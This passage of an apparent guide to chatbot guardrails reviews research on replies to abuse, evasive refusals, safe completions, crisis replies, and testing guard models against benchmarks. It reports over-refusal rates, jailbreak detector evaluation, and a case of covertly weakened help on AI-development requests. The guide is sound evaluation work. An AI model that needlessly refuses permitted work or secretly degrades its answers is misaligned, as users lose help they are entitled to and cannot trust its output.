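| "I don't know" | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.453 | 0.434 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 | 0.410 | 0.380 | 0.432 |
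| Vague answer | 0.401 | 0.376 | 0.417 | 0.483 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.345 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

Polite refusal came first overall, but the commercial assistants rarely used it. Cortana politely refused 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

The averages are close together compared with how much individual scores varied. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen polite refusal would score higher than a randomly chosen insult from the bot only about 69% of the time. The definition of "appropriate" may also have raised the scores of polite refusals, because the researchers told raters to judge what would be acceptable at work.

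The ratings varied with the type of abuse and the rater's age. Telling the user off did fairly well after an insult but poorly after a question like "Are you gay?", which some users may ask out of curiosity. Raters aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second, while those aged 45 and over ranked them last. The age comparison included only 190 raters, so the smaller differences between groups may not be reliable.

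Chin, Molefi and Yi studied in 2020 how an agent's replies to abuse make the abusive person feel. Participants talked to three agents, one that avoided the abuse, one that empathised and one that retaliated, and reported their emotions after each session. They felt less anger and more guilt with the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent the least appropriate and competent. But as Dinan and colleagues note, the researchers had assigned these volunteers to insult, threaten or swear at the agents. Guilt about following those instructions may not predict how people behave when they choose to swear at a smart speaker at home.

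### What abusive users did next

*ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, calls the results of this early work inconclusive because the studies used neither live systems nor real users. Two months earlier, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) had published an experiment that used both, *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. They tested replies on people who talked to Stanford's Alexa Prize socialbot, Chirpy Cardinal, between May and August 2020.

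The team compiled the 500 most common overtly offensive messages and wrote patterns to catch them. When a user sent one, the bot picked one strategy for the whole conversation and chose among several scripted replies that followed it. The main outcome was the share of conversations in which the user said something else offensive. For users who didn't, the team counted how many more turns the conversation lasted.

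The table also includes repeat-offence rates from the team's earlier competition paper, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020).

| Reply | Repeat offence, earlier paper | Repeat offence, main experiment | Further turns if no repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 55.4% | 91.8% | 1.1 |
| Avoid, with name | 39.1% | 93.8% | 1.1 |
| Avoid and redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% | 13.5 |
| Avoid and redirect, with name | 34.6% | 40.6% | 16.3 |
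| Confront and redirect | 56.7% | 47.1% | 12.3 |
| Empathise and redirect | 46.1% | 43.2% | 13.1 |
| Ask why | 52.0% | 95.2% | 1.1 |
| Ask why, with name | 63.8% | 94.7% | 2.4 |

In both papers, the most successful reply avoided the subject, used the person's name and asked about something else, as in "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter. So, who's your favorite musician?"

In the main experiment, redirecting made by far the largest difference, halving repeat offences even though these conversations lasted much longer and so gave users more chances to offend. Without it, more than nine in ten users offended again, usually in the next turn, and most of the others left almost at once. This is probably because a question gives users something to answer, whereas after "I'd rather not talk about that" they can only repeat themselves or leave. Asking why was no better, since it mostly prompted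 users to repeat the offence rather than reflect on it, as Li and colleagues had hoped.

The earlier paper shows no benefit from redirecting unless the bot also used the name or empathised. The two papers detected offensive messages differently, which could raise or lower all the rates but seems unlikely to hide an effect this large. The main experiment is better evidence because it was much bigger, with 836 to 1,859 conversations per strategy.

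The evidence for using names is weaker than the table suggests. The bot could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves to a socialbot may be easier to win back. Names also made no difference in the main experiment when the bot didn't redirect.

The advantage of empathy over plain avoidance is also small, at 3.4 percentage points. That just passes the usual test of significance, but the team made nine such comparisons and acknowledges that it didn't correct for this. The paper's margins of error match one standard error, so the 95% intervals should be about twice as wide.

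### Why the results seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement is over what to call each strategy. Cercas Curry and Rieser's example of a polite refusal is "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", which Li and colleagues would have called avoidance. The vague answers that onlookers ranked near the bottom, such as "I'm still figuring that out", don't clearly refuse anything.

When the labels are matched up, the reply that onlookers liked best almost never stopped the abuse. These findings are compatible because the onlookers judged manners and weren't asked to predict what the user would do next. A polite refusal followed by a question about something else should do well on both measures.

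A low rate of repeat offences doesn't prove that a response is good either, as Dinan and colleagues warn. Li and colleagues have the same worry about their own best strategy. More than half of the offensive messages were sexual, and Alexa had a female voice by default. If the bot cheerfully changes the subject, users may learn that harassment has no consequences.

In their data, confronting the user before redirecting led to repeat offences in 47.1% of conversations, compared with 46.6% for avoiding and redirecting. The true difference could be a few points either way, but there is no sign that a short statement of disapproval does much harm. A developer who thinks the bot should object to harassment can therefore add "That's not an acceptable thing to say" before the new question.

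A complaint about the bot needs a different reply from abuse. Chirpy Cardinal apologised when a message was more critical than offensive, which makes sense because a user who says "you're useless" after three wrong answers has reason to complain.

All these results come from tests of chatbots and voice assistants between 2018 and 2020, when they often conversed poorly. A current model can redirect the conversation to something the user mentioned earlier, which should work better than asking about musicians, but the experiment would be worth repeating.

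### Listening without agreeing

Changing the subject is a poor response to someone who is angry about their boss. For cases like this, the Madrid team behind THAURUS built a module inspired by ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages clients to talk and doesn't offer opinions.

Detoxify and the team's classifier for the target of a remark determined when the system used the module. The module moved through a fixed set of conversational stages, depending on the type of remark the user made. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues trained it to recognise these types using 1,083 example sentences. ChatGPT wrote most of them, and the team checked them all by hand.

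In April and May 2023, users gave an average of 3.33 stars to conversations in which the module appeared and 2.95 to the rest. The team calls this a clear advantage, but nobody assigned conversations to the two groups at random, so the module may not be the cause. People who are enjoying themselves talk for longer, which gives the module more chances to appear and could make it look better than it is. But Chirpy Cardinal's users gave lower ratings to conversations that contained offensive remarks, which would make the module look worse than it is. The real effect could be larger or smaller than 0.38 stars, or zero.

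THAURUS also had a feature that imitated cartoon characters such as Mickey Mouse. Conversations that used it got 3.21 stars, compared with 3.08 for those that didn't. This feature has little in common with psychotherapy, so part of both differences may reflect which conversations reach an optional feature.

Choosing at random between the module and the usual reply each time the module's conditions were met would have tested the module's effect on ratings. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 stars, so about 250 rated conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.38 stars. Detecting a difference of 0.2 stars would take about 900 in each group.

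Unlike changing the subject, listening risks encouraging the user to continue. In Cercas Curry and Rieser's study, a chatbot answered a remark about watching porn with "Please tell me more about that!", which the researchers classed as flirtatious. The same reply to a racist remark would invite more racism. The module therefore suits complaints about other people, but not sexual remarks or hatred of a group.

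Using a generative model instead of a script doesn't remove this risk, because many such models were trained on online discussions. *Just Say No* (2021) examined replies in 500 offensive Reddit threads and found that the human replies were often offensive and often agreed with the offensive post. DialoGPT's replies were offensive about 30% of the time and GPT-3's 41%. Further training on safe conversations reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Developers in 2026 can instead instruct a language model to acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing the opinion, and run an output check on the reply together with the message before it.

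### What an evasive answer costs

An evasive answer takes a minute to write, fits almost any message and contains no facts that could be wrong. Little more is needed to respond to an insult, but an evasive answer doesn't help a user who wanted something.

When Chirpy Cardinal had no better reply, it used a line like "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that", which the Stanford team found made users feel ignored. Where possible, the team replaced this line with a sentence from a neural model that acknowledged what the user had said, followed by a prompt on another subject. The team filtered out generated sentences that asked questions or gave advice. The new replies could work well, but the model was usually the slowest part of the system, and its output went unused whenever another component had a better reply.

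Users of much better chatbots still dislike evasive answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, invented answers and, for most participants, refusals. Some people saw two refusals and others four. Half of those who saw refusals also got a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough information or that the information conflicted.

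People were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented ones, then refusals, although they could tell that the invented answers were less accurate. These are the average ratings of the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When refusals were more common, the increase was too small to be significant, perhaps because participants had already read each stock reason twice. A chatbot that explains every refusal in the same words may have the same problem.

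Even when they came with a reason, rare refusals lowered average satisfaction over the 18 questions from 3.38 to 3.21. The refusals' own low ratings account for nearly all of this drop, since replacing two ordinary replies with two rated 1.91 should lower the average by (3.38 − 1.91) × 2 ÷ 18, or 0.16. The refusals didn't seem to make people less satisfied with the other answers, but they didn't make those answers more credible either.

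These refusals expressed uncertainty rather than safety concerns, and the participants had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer. The ranking still matters to a developer who uses ratings to adjust a guard, because users would rate a confident made-up answer above an honest refusal.

An evasive reply can have worse results than a low rating. Someone who asks whether they can double their painkillers and gets "Let's talk about something else" may double them anyway. A good curated response states what the chatbot won't do and where to get help, such as "I can't advise on doses, but a pharmacist can tell you whether it's safe to take more." This is almost as easy to write as the evasive version.

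### Partial answers and safe completions

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling requests that could be harmful or innocent, depending on the user's motive. One request was for classic jokes, which the user might want to put in a coffee-table book or use to offend people. Each of the 480 participants imagined having an assigned motive, read a reply and reported their reactions.

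Participants liked full answers best, whatever their supposed motive, and flat refusals least. Refusing with a reason and offering related information were two other strategies, and both did somewhat better than a flat refusal. The best alternative to a full answer was "partial compliance", which gives general information and leaves out anything the user could act on. Its negative effect on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction was less than half that of a flat refusal.

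The nine language models the team tested seldom complied partially with requests. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance lowest, so training may have discouraged it.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as giving a deliberately vague answer without mentioning that anything is missing. That may be why it felt better than a refusal, but users could mistake the vague answer for a complete one. A chatbot can instead give the general information and say that it has left out the details. Users might like this less, but they would still get more information than from a refusal.

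Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give partial answers. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with training a model only to answer or refuse. The company's earlier model o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. It answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and refused the more bluntly worded one. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

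"Safe-completion" training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The model then writes its own replies, and each one earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct answers. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, so possible replies to a question about that might score as follows (the numbers are made up):

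| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for stealing a particular model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the training multiplies the scores, helpfulness cannot make up for a clearly unsafe reply. If it added them instead, the instructions would get 0.9, close to the flat refusal's 1.1. The policy makes an exception for users who state a harmful aim, and the model should refuse them even general information.

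OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained on safe completions was safer on requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Across its experiments, OpenAI found that the remaining failures were less severe and the replies more helpful. It measured helpfulness only on safe replies, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

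An input check in front of such a model would block the request before the model could give a partial answer. Borderline requests should therefore usually go through to the model, and an output check should screen the response. Some products need an unmistakable refusal, for example to comply with a regulator's rules. For these, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to keep the refusal while steering the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

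### Handing over to another model or a person

A guard can also send a flagged request to a less dangerous model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers check every request and send those about offensive hacking techniques, along with many about subjects such as virology and drug design, to an Opus model instead. Anthropic warns that even people doing routine security work should expect their requests to be rerouted often, and it advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

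*Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users see a message when the less powerful model is answering. They may not lose much, since Fable 5 scored only four points higher than its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, on a general index of ability. The method requires a second model that is both capable and safe enough for the subject, so it does little for a developer worried about medical advice or abuse.

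At launch, Anthropic also limited Claude's help with some requests without telling users. The company had reduced Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, according to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and it backed down within a day, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also describes the reversal in Fortune.

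A hidden limit is harder to evade because an attacker can't tell which wording triggered it. But wrongly flagged users can't see what happened either, so they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. If the handover is visible, they can rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

Handing over to a person suits cases that need a human decision, such as a disputed payment or a threat against another customer. The person should receive the conversation so far, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. If nobody is available, the chatbot should say so and say when someone will be, because telling the user "I'm transferring you" and then leaving them without a reply is worse than an evasive answer.

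### Replies to a mention of suicide

A user who writes "I don't want to be here any more" shouldn't get a question about musicians, even though that kind of reply worked best against abuse. Self-harm therefore needs its own category in the guard, and its reply should take priority when a message triggers several checks, because people in distress may also swear.

A fixed crisis reply might read:

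```
Thank you for telling me. It sounds as if things are very hard.
I'm an AI, so I can't call anyone for you.
If you might hurt yourself now, call {emergency_number}.
You can talk to a trained person at {helpline}.
You can also keep talking to me here.
```

The reply acknowledges the message, states that no human has been alerted, and separates immediate danger from the need to talk. The last line matters because a helpline number on its own can feel like a dismissal. In the United States, the slots would contain 911 and 988, which takes calls and texts; in the United Kingdom, 999 and the Samaritans' 116 123. If the user's country is unknown, the software should show several options or ask. Somebody on the team should check the numbers regularly.

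The reply deliberately doesn't reprimand the user, promise secrecy or mention any method of suicide. It also doesn't ask "Are you safe right now?", which is a good question only if the chatbot can handle the answer "no".

California and New York now require some of this by law. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many of these notices they issued. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Neither law prescribes the exact wording of the referral.

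California's reports will count referrals, not what happened afterwards. An operator could double its figure by lowering a threshold without helping anyone.

There is little direct evidence that these notices help. The most relevant experiment is a 2019 trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock on Koko, an online peer-support service. When a classifier flagged someone as being in crisis, the service gave them either the usual list of crisis resources or the list plus a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using it. People who got the exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service when asked a few hours later. The trial didn't compare a list with no list, and it measured reported use, not suicide attempts. But it suggests that addressing people's reasons for not calling is better than just giving them a number.

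A language model can have that conversation more flexibly than a script. But Anthropic's tests showed that current models are less reliable in long conversations than with a single message, so the fixed reply should appear first and stay visible, for instance as a banner, while the model continues the conversation under a strict output check. Repeating the reply in full after every message would probably drive the user away.

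## Testing the stack and keeping it in repair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "are you a bloody robot?" The pattern layer recognises a question about the bot's identity, and the offensive-content classifier flags the swearing. Both layers would pass if tested separately, but the chatbot can send only one reply. If the developer gave abuse priority, the user gets a reprimand instead of an answer.

Many faults arise between layers, so a team has to test the whole chatbot as well as its parts. The software might pass four messages to a classifier trained on single messages, or pick a prewritten reply whose slots are empty. A background task might call the generative model directly and skip the guard. AI in Testing Daily's podcast episode *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends checking that no such route exists.

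### A test plan

The tests in this table go to the complete chatbot, with its live settings, and check the reply that the user would receive.

| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | "How do I kill a Python process?" | The model answers as usual |
| Known offensive messages | The commonest insults in the chatbot's own logs | The user gets the curated response for that kind of insult |
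| Multi-turn cases | A hateful remark, to which the model drafts "I agree with you!" | The output check blocks the draft |
| Each supported language | Insults and harmless slang from native speakers | The guard flags the insults and passes the slang |
| A failed check | The guard model stops responding during a chat | The chatbot follows its fallback plan and logs the failure |

The Python question is adapted from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The same test should include both harmless look-alikes and offensive messages, because a guard could pass a test of offensive messages alone by flagging everything, or a test of look-alikes alone by flagging nothing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, measures over-refusal together with the opposite error, compliance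 with harmful requests.

The plan needs a random sample of ordinary messages as well as difficult cases, because scores on difficult cases don't give the error rate in ordinary use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that a detector may do worse on deliberately difficult harmless cases than on typical traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own test of a pattern-based guard, which had a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 68.8%. Of the 29 cases in that test, 11 were designed to slip past the guard's patterns. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%, even on similar cases.

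Multi-turn tests should continue after the guard has acted, because the conversation history can go wrong at that point. AI in Testing Daily suggests one chat that contains a blocked message, a harmless message whose reply the guard blocks, and an action the assistant isn't allowed to take. The tester checks whether the screen recovers after each one.

Good results in English are weak evidence of how well a guard works in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that guards from every model family scored highest in English. Testing software can also work less well outside English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a popular benchmark whose refusal detector works only in English. To test in French and German, the researchers compiled lists of refusal phrases from what the models wrote in those languages, since translated English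 phrases might not match.

The team can test how the chatbot handles a failed check by making the guard model time out or return a server error mid-chat. AI in Testing Daily advises that the application should always stop safely. Some chatbots can reasonably continue with their remaining checks instead. In either case, the test should confirm that the chatbot does what the team decided.

### Why people have to judge the results

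The quickest way to score thousands of replies is to run a classifier on them. Xu and colleagues point out that if the guard uses the same classifier, the guarded bot "will appear to be perfect".

Suppose a bot drafts 1,000 replies, 100 of them offensive, and the classifier catches 90. The guard replaces those 90 with prewritten replies, and the other 10 go out. If the same classifier then scores the 1,000 replies that were sent, it misses the same 10 and flags none, just as it would if it had missed 60.

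Testing with a different classifier doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. If both were trained on the same data, they probably miss many of the same replies. Xu and colleagues therefore relied on human judges to evaluate their guarded bots.

Current language models are much better judges than the classifiers of 2020, but they can share mistakes too. For *Safety-Flag*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 benchmark items. Their agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with each other was 0.92. This small difference could come from errors in the labels, or the models could sometimes make the same mistake. A model can do most of the scoring if people check a random sample of its verdicts, and it should preferably come from a different developer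 than the guard model.

People should also look at failed tests before anyone changes the guard, because sometimes the test's label is wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives results on an English benchmark both with the original labels and after correcting some of them. The paper presents a new guard, so its developers had a reason to find fault with the labels, but a team that never checks labels may change guard behavior that was already correct.

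### How many tests are enough

If each test has the same probability p of failing, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.0998%. If the rate were any higher, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be less than 5%. The table gives the same bound for other results.

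| Tests | No failures | 1 failure | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.05% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.035% |

The number of errors that a 0.1% rate allows depends on whether the team tested offensive or harmless messages. In the earlier example, the chatbot has a million turns, of which 30,000 are offensive. A guard that caught all of 3,000 offensive test messages could still miss up to 0.1% of the offensive turns, or 30. If it passed all of 3,000 harmless test messages, it could still wrongly flag up to 970 harmless turns.

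The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble live ones and don't depend on each other. A set of 3,000 rewordings of 30 insults is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. The bound also doesn't apply if the developers have already used the messages to repair the guard. Developers who fix each failure and rerun the same test will eventually reach zero failures, even if the guard still fails on new messages. They should keep a separate set of messages for measurement and replace it regularly.

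### Scores on current benchmarks

Two well-known benchmarks of needless refusal are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on prompts from ten public test suites and described the classic suites for needless refusal as "close to saturated", meaning models have little room left to improve on them.

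Models can still refuse prompts needlessly. One that answers all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts could still refuse up to 1.2% of similar ones. The small models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* refused more when the prompt mentioned a legal setting. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people from various social groups. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than their predecessors, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more, and its 9-billion-parameter version needlessly refused 7.71% of prompts in one task and 13.18% in another.

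Guard models still make many mistakes of this kind. *Exstill* (2026) compares several on the same test items, in English and five other languages. Llama Guard 4 raised the fewest false alarms, at 6.8%, but its F1 in English was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's own 4-billion-parameter guard. That guard came within a point of the strongest model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. The comparison somewhat favours guards that have a "controversial" label as well as "safe" and "unsafe", because for each benchmark it counts "controversial" as whichever of the other two gives the better score.

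*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found much the same about Llama Guard. Versions 3 and 4 correctly classified 94.80% and 93.21% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in a benchmark called PHTest, but they did worse than other guards on sets that also contained harmful messages. Qwen3Guard had the opposite weakness and became more likely to flag harmless prompts as the number of suspicious words in them increased.

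A single score can hide which of these errors a guard makes. The next table shows four general-purpose models from *Safety-Flag*, which draws about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
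| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5.4 mini are within a point of each other in accuracy. At these rates, though, GPT-5.4 mini would raise 86,330 fewer false flags on the million turns from the earlier example and miss 3,210 more harmful ones. Both models should raise far fewer false flags on ordinary traffic, but the choice between them would still depend on which error does more harm. Dedicated guards raised fewer false flags than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harm of kinds that their documentation doesn't cover.

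The paper *Beyond AUROC* (2026) suggests it is better to compare jailbreak detectors at the same false-positive rate. A team first decides what rate its users can tolerate, then sets each detector's threshold to meet it and compares what share of each type of attack the detectors catch.

### How well benchmarks predict live results

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores for five guards on many test sets, including ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot, and one from OpenAI.

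| Guard | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 71.4 | 50.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 71.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 66.1 | 54.9 |

The five guards rank in exactly the opposite order on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set. A chatbot developer who chose the best guard on OpenAI's set would get the worst of the five at judging messages like those in ToxicChat.

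Detectors often learn the peculiarities of their training sets along with the difference between harmful and harmless text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets. ROC-AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (out of 100) on test messages from the datasets used in training than on messages from a dataset left out of training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the guard with the best overall accuracy did far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

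A classifier trained on one chatbot's conversations may do much worse on another's, even when the two bots are very similar. The Stanford team behind Chirpy Cardinal used data from another Alexa Prize socialbot to train a classifier to recognise what a user was doing in each turn, such as answering, complaining or asking a question. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* reports that the classifier had an F1 of 0.78 on the other bot's conversations but only 0.53 on Chirpy Cardinal's.

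OpenAI has compared predictions with live results, although for its models' behaviour rather than for guards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model counted the kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and did the same for live traffic after the launch.

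When the live rate of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replayed conversations of whether it would rise or fall were correct 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This comparison covers only the types of disallowed content in the usual test, nine at the most recent launch, so neither percentage is precise.

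Replaying conversations was less successful at predicting exact rates. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model worked about as well on average, because many of the rates barely changed. Replay was better for the rates that did change, which developers most need to know about.

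Public benchmarks are still useful for narrowing the choice to a few guards. The team can then replay its own conversations through each and have people label a sample of the results. The sample needn't be large if the guards differ widely, since the ranking in *Safety-Flag* was stable with about 100 items from each benchmark.

Published results for whole stacks are even less helpful. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looked at six published systems and found usable false-positive rates for only three, each measured under different conditions.

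### Genuine2's repair cycle

The pattern rules in Genuine2, the Madrid team's earlier socialbot, flagged about 20,000 turns. Reading them all at five seconds each would take 28 hours, so the team used software to group turns with similar meanings into at most 30 clusters. Reading 20 turns from each of 30 clusters takes less than an hour and covers most of the common kinds of message.

The clusters revealed harmless messages that the rules had flagged, including mentions of Mozart and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A developer might have expected a title containing "kill" to cause trouble, but few would have thought to test "Mozart". The team revised both the rules and the replies. Clusters help with both because they show what people were talking about when they received a particular reply.

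Clustering can miss rarer mistakes. With 30 clusters, the average one has nearly 700 turns, so a rule that misfired 20 times may not show up in a sample. Clustering also groups turns by subject, not by whether the flag was correct, so a hateful remark about a religion can end up in the same cluster as a polite question about it. Because the team clustered only flagged turns, this method couldn't find offensive messages that the rules had missed.

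*CorrectGuard* (2026) describes a newer way to choose what to review, in which a small model estimates how likely each of the guard's decisions is to be right. When the researchers sorted decisions by this estimate and divided them into five groups, the share of correct decisions rose from the lowest group to the highest for every guard they tried. A reviewer who starts with the lowest scores should find more mistakes per hour. The review can also include messages that the guard passed. The team still has to review some decisions at random to estimate the overall error rate.

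### Where rules repay their upkeep

After this work, the Madrid team concluded that regular expressions don't scale. The Stanford team's experience was more encouraging. The 500 most common offensive utterances made up 53% of all those it had collected, and the team sorted them by hand into six categories, including sexual remarks, insults and criticism, so that Chirpy Cardinal could use a reply that suited the offence. These 500 probably made up less than 53% of all offensive messages, because the team had collected only those its word list could detect.

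Both experiences make sense if a few offensive phrases are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies often follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. If offensive phrases did the same, and the top 500 covered 53%, longer lists would cover:

| Phrases on the list | Share of offensive messages covered |
|---|---|
| 50 | 35% |
| 500 | 53% |
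| 1,000 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 71% |

The 50 most common phrases would cover 35% of offensive turns, and the 500 phrases after the Stanford team's list would add only 5 points. Among 30,000 offensive turns, the most common phrase would occur about 2,300 times and the thousandth about twice. A rule for the thousandth phrase could easily do more harm than good, because matching one unforeseen harmless use would cancel out its benefit.

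Looser patterns let a list catch a few more messages. For the later experiment on replies to abuse, Li and colleagues wrote patterns that also matched longer messages ending in one of 500 common phrases, such as a message that put "i want to talk about" before the phrase. On a sample of 500 messages they labelled by hand, the patterns had a recall of 64.4% and a precision of 91.7%.

They also tested a rule that flagged any message containing a phrase from a broad list, and report 100% recall and 82.6% precision. The recall figure may be circular, because the sample came from the first round of data collection, in which the team had used a phrase list to find offensive messages. If the sample contained only messages that this list had flagged, the rule couldn't have missed any of them.

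On these figures, rules are worth maintaining for the few hundred most common messages. Rules for single words need more and more exceptions as users mention more books and composers. The Stanford figures come from a voice assistant, whose speech recogniser spells words consistently, so a list of the same length would probably cover a smaller share of typed messages.

### Changing each part of the guard

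The times in this table are rough estimates for a small team.

| Part | Who can change it | Time needed | What a change can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A developer | Minutes | Harmless messages with the same words |
| Trained classifier | An engineer, with people to label examples | Days or weeks | The threshold, and decisions on unrelated messages |
| Written policy | Policy or legal staff, with a developer to test it | Minutes to edit, hours to test | Decisions in categories that nobody meant to change |
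| Reply library | Writers, with expert review of sensitive replies | Minutes, plus the review | Slots, translations and consistency with the bot's persona |

A trained classifier is the slowest layer to change because it needs new examples, but it may not need many. The Stanford team first trained its turn classifier on up to 62,150 of the bot's own turns, which the classifier itself had labelled, but F1 rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. Then the team labelled 2,407 turns by hand, and F1 rose to 0.81. To save time, the annotators started from the classifier's guess for each turn and corrected it where it was wrong.

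The labels don't have to be perfect either. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) randomly corrupted the training labels of an encoder with 395 million parameters. The encoder's F1 score fell by only 0.81 points for each 10% of labels corrupted, and was still 80.56 when 30% were wrong. However, a classifier can average out random errors like these, but not a consistent bias against a dialect.

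The paper also argues that a small encoder takes less work to retrain than a guard model that writes out its reasoning. After each policy change, the guard model's developers have to produce new reasoning for the whole training set, while the encoder needs only new labels.

A guard model that takes its policy as text doesn't need retraining when the policy changes, but an edit can affect scores for unrelated messages. A new sentence about medical advice could raise the scores of messages about cooking with alcohol, and the team won't know unless it reruns all the tests. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, recommends calibrating the thresholds of such a guard with both deterministic tests and tests on the real model. A deterministic test can give the application a made-up score of 0.8 and check that it blocks the message. This test is fast and gives the same result every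 time, but only a test on the real model can show whether a particular message would score 0.8.

The reply library has no effect on what the guard flags, so changes to it are the easiest to contain. However, users receive its text exactly as written, and a mistake in a helpline number would reach every user who needed it, so a second person should check replies of that kind.

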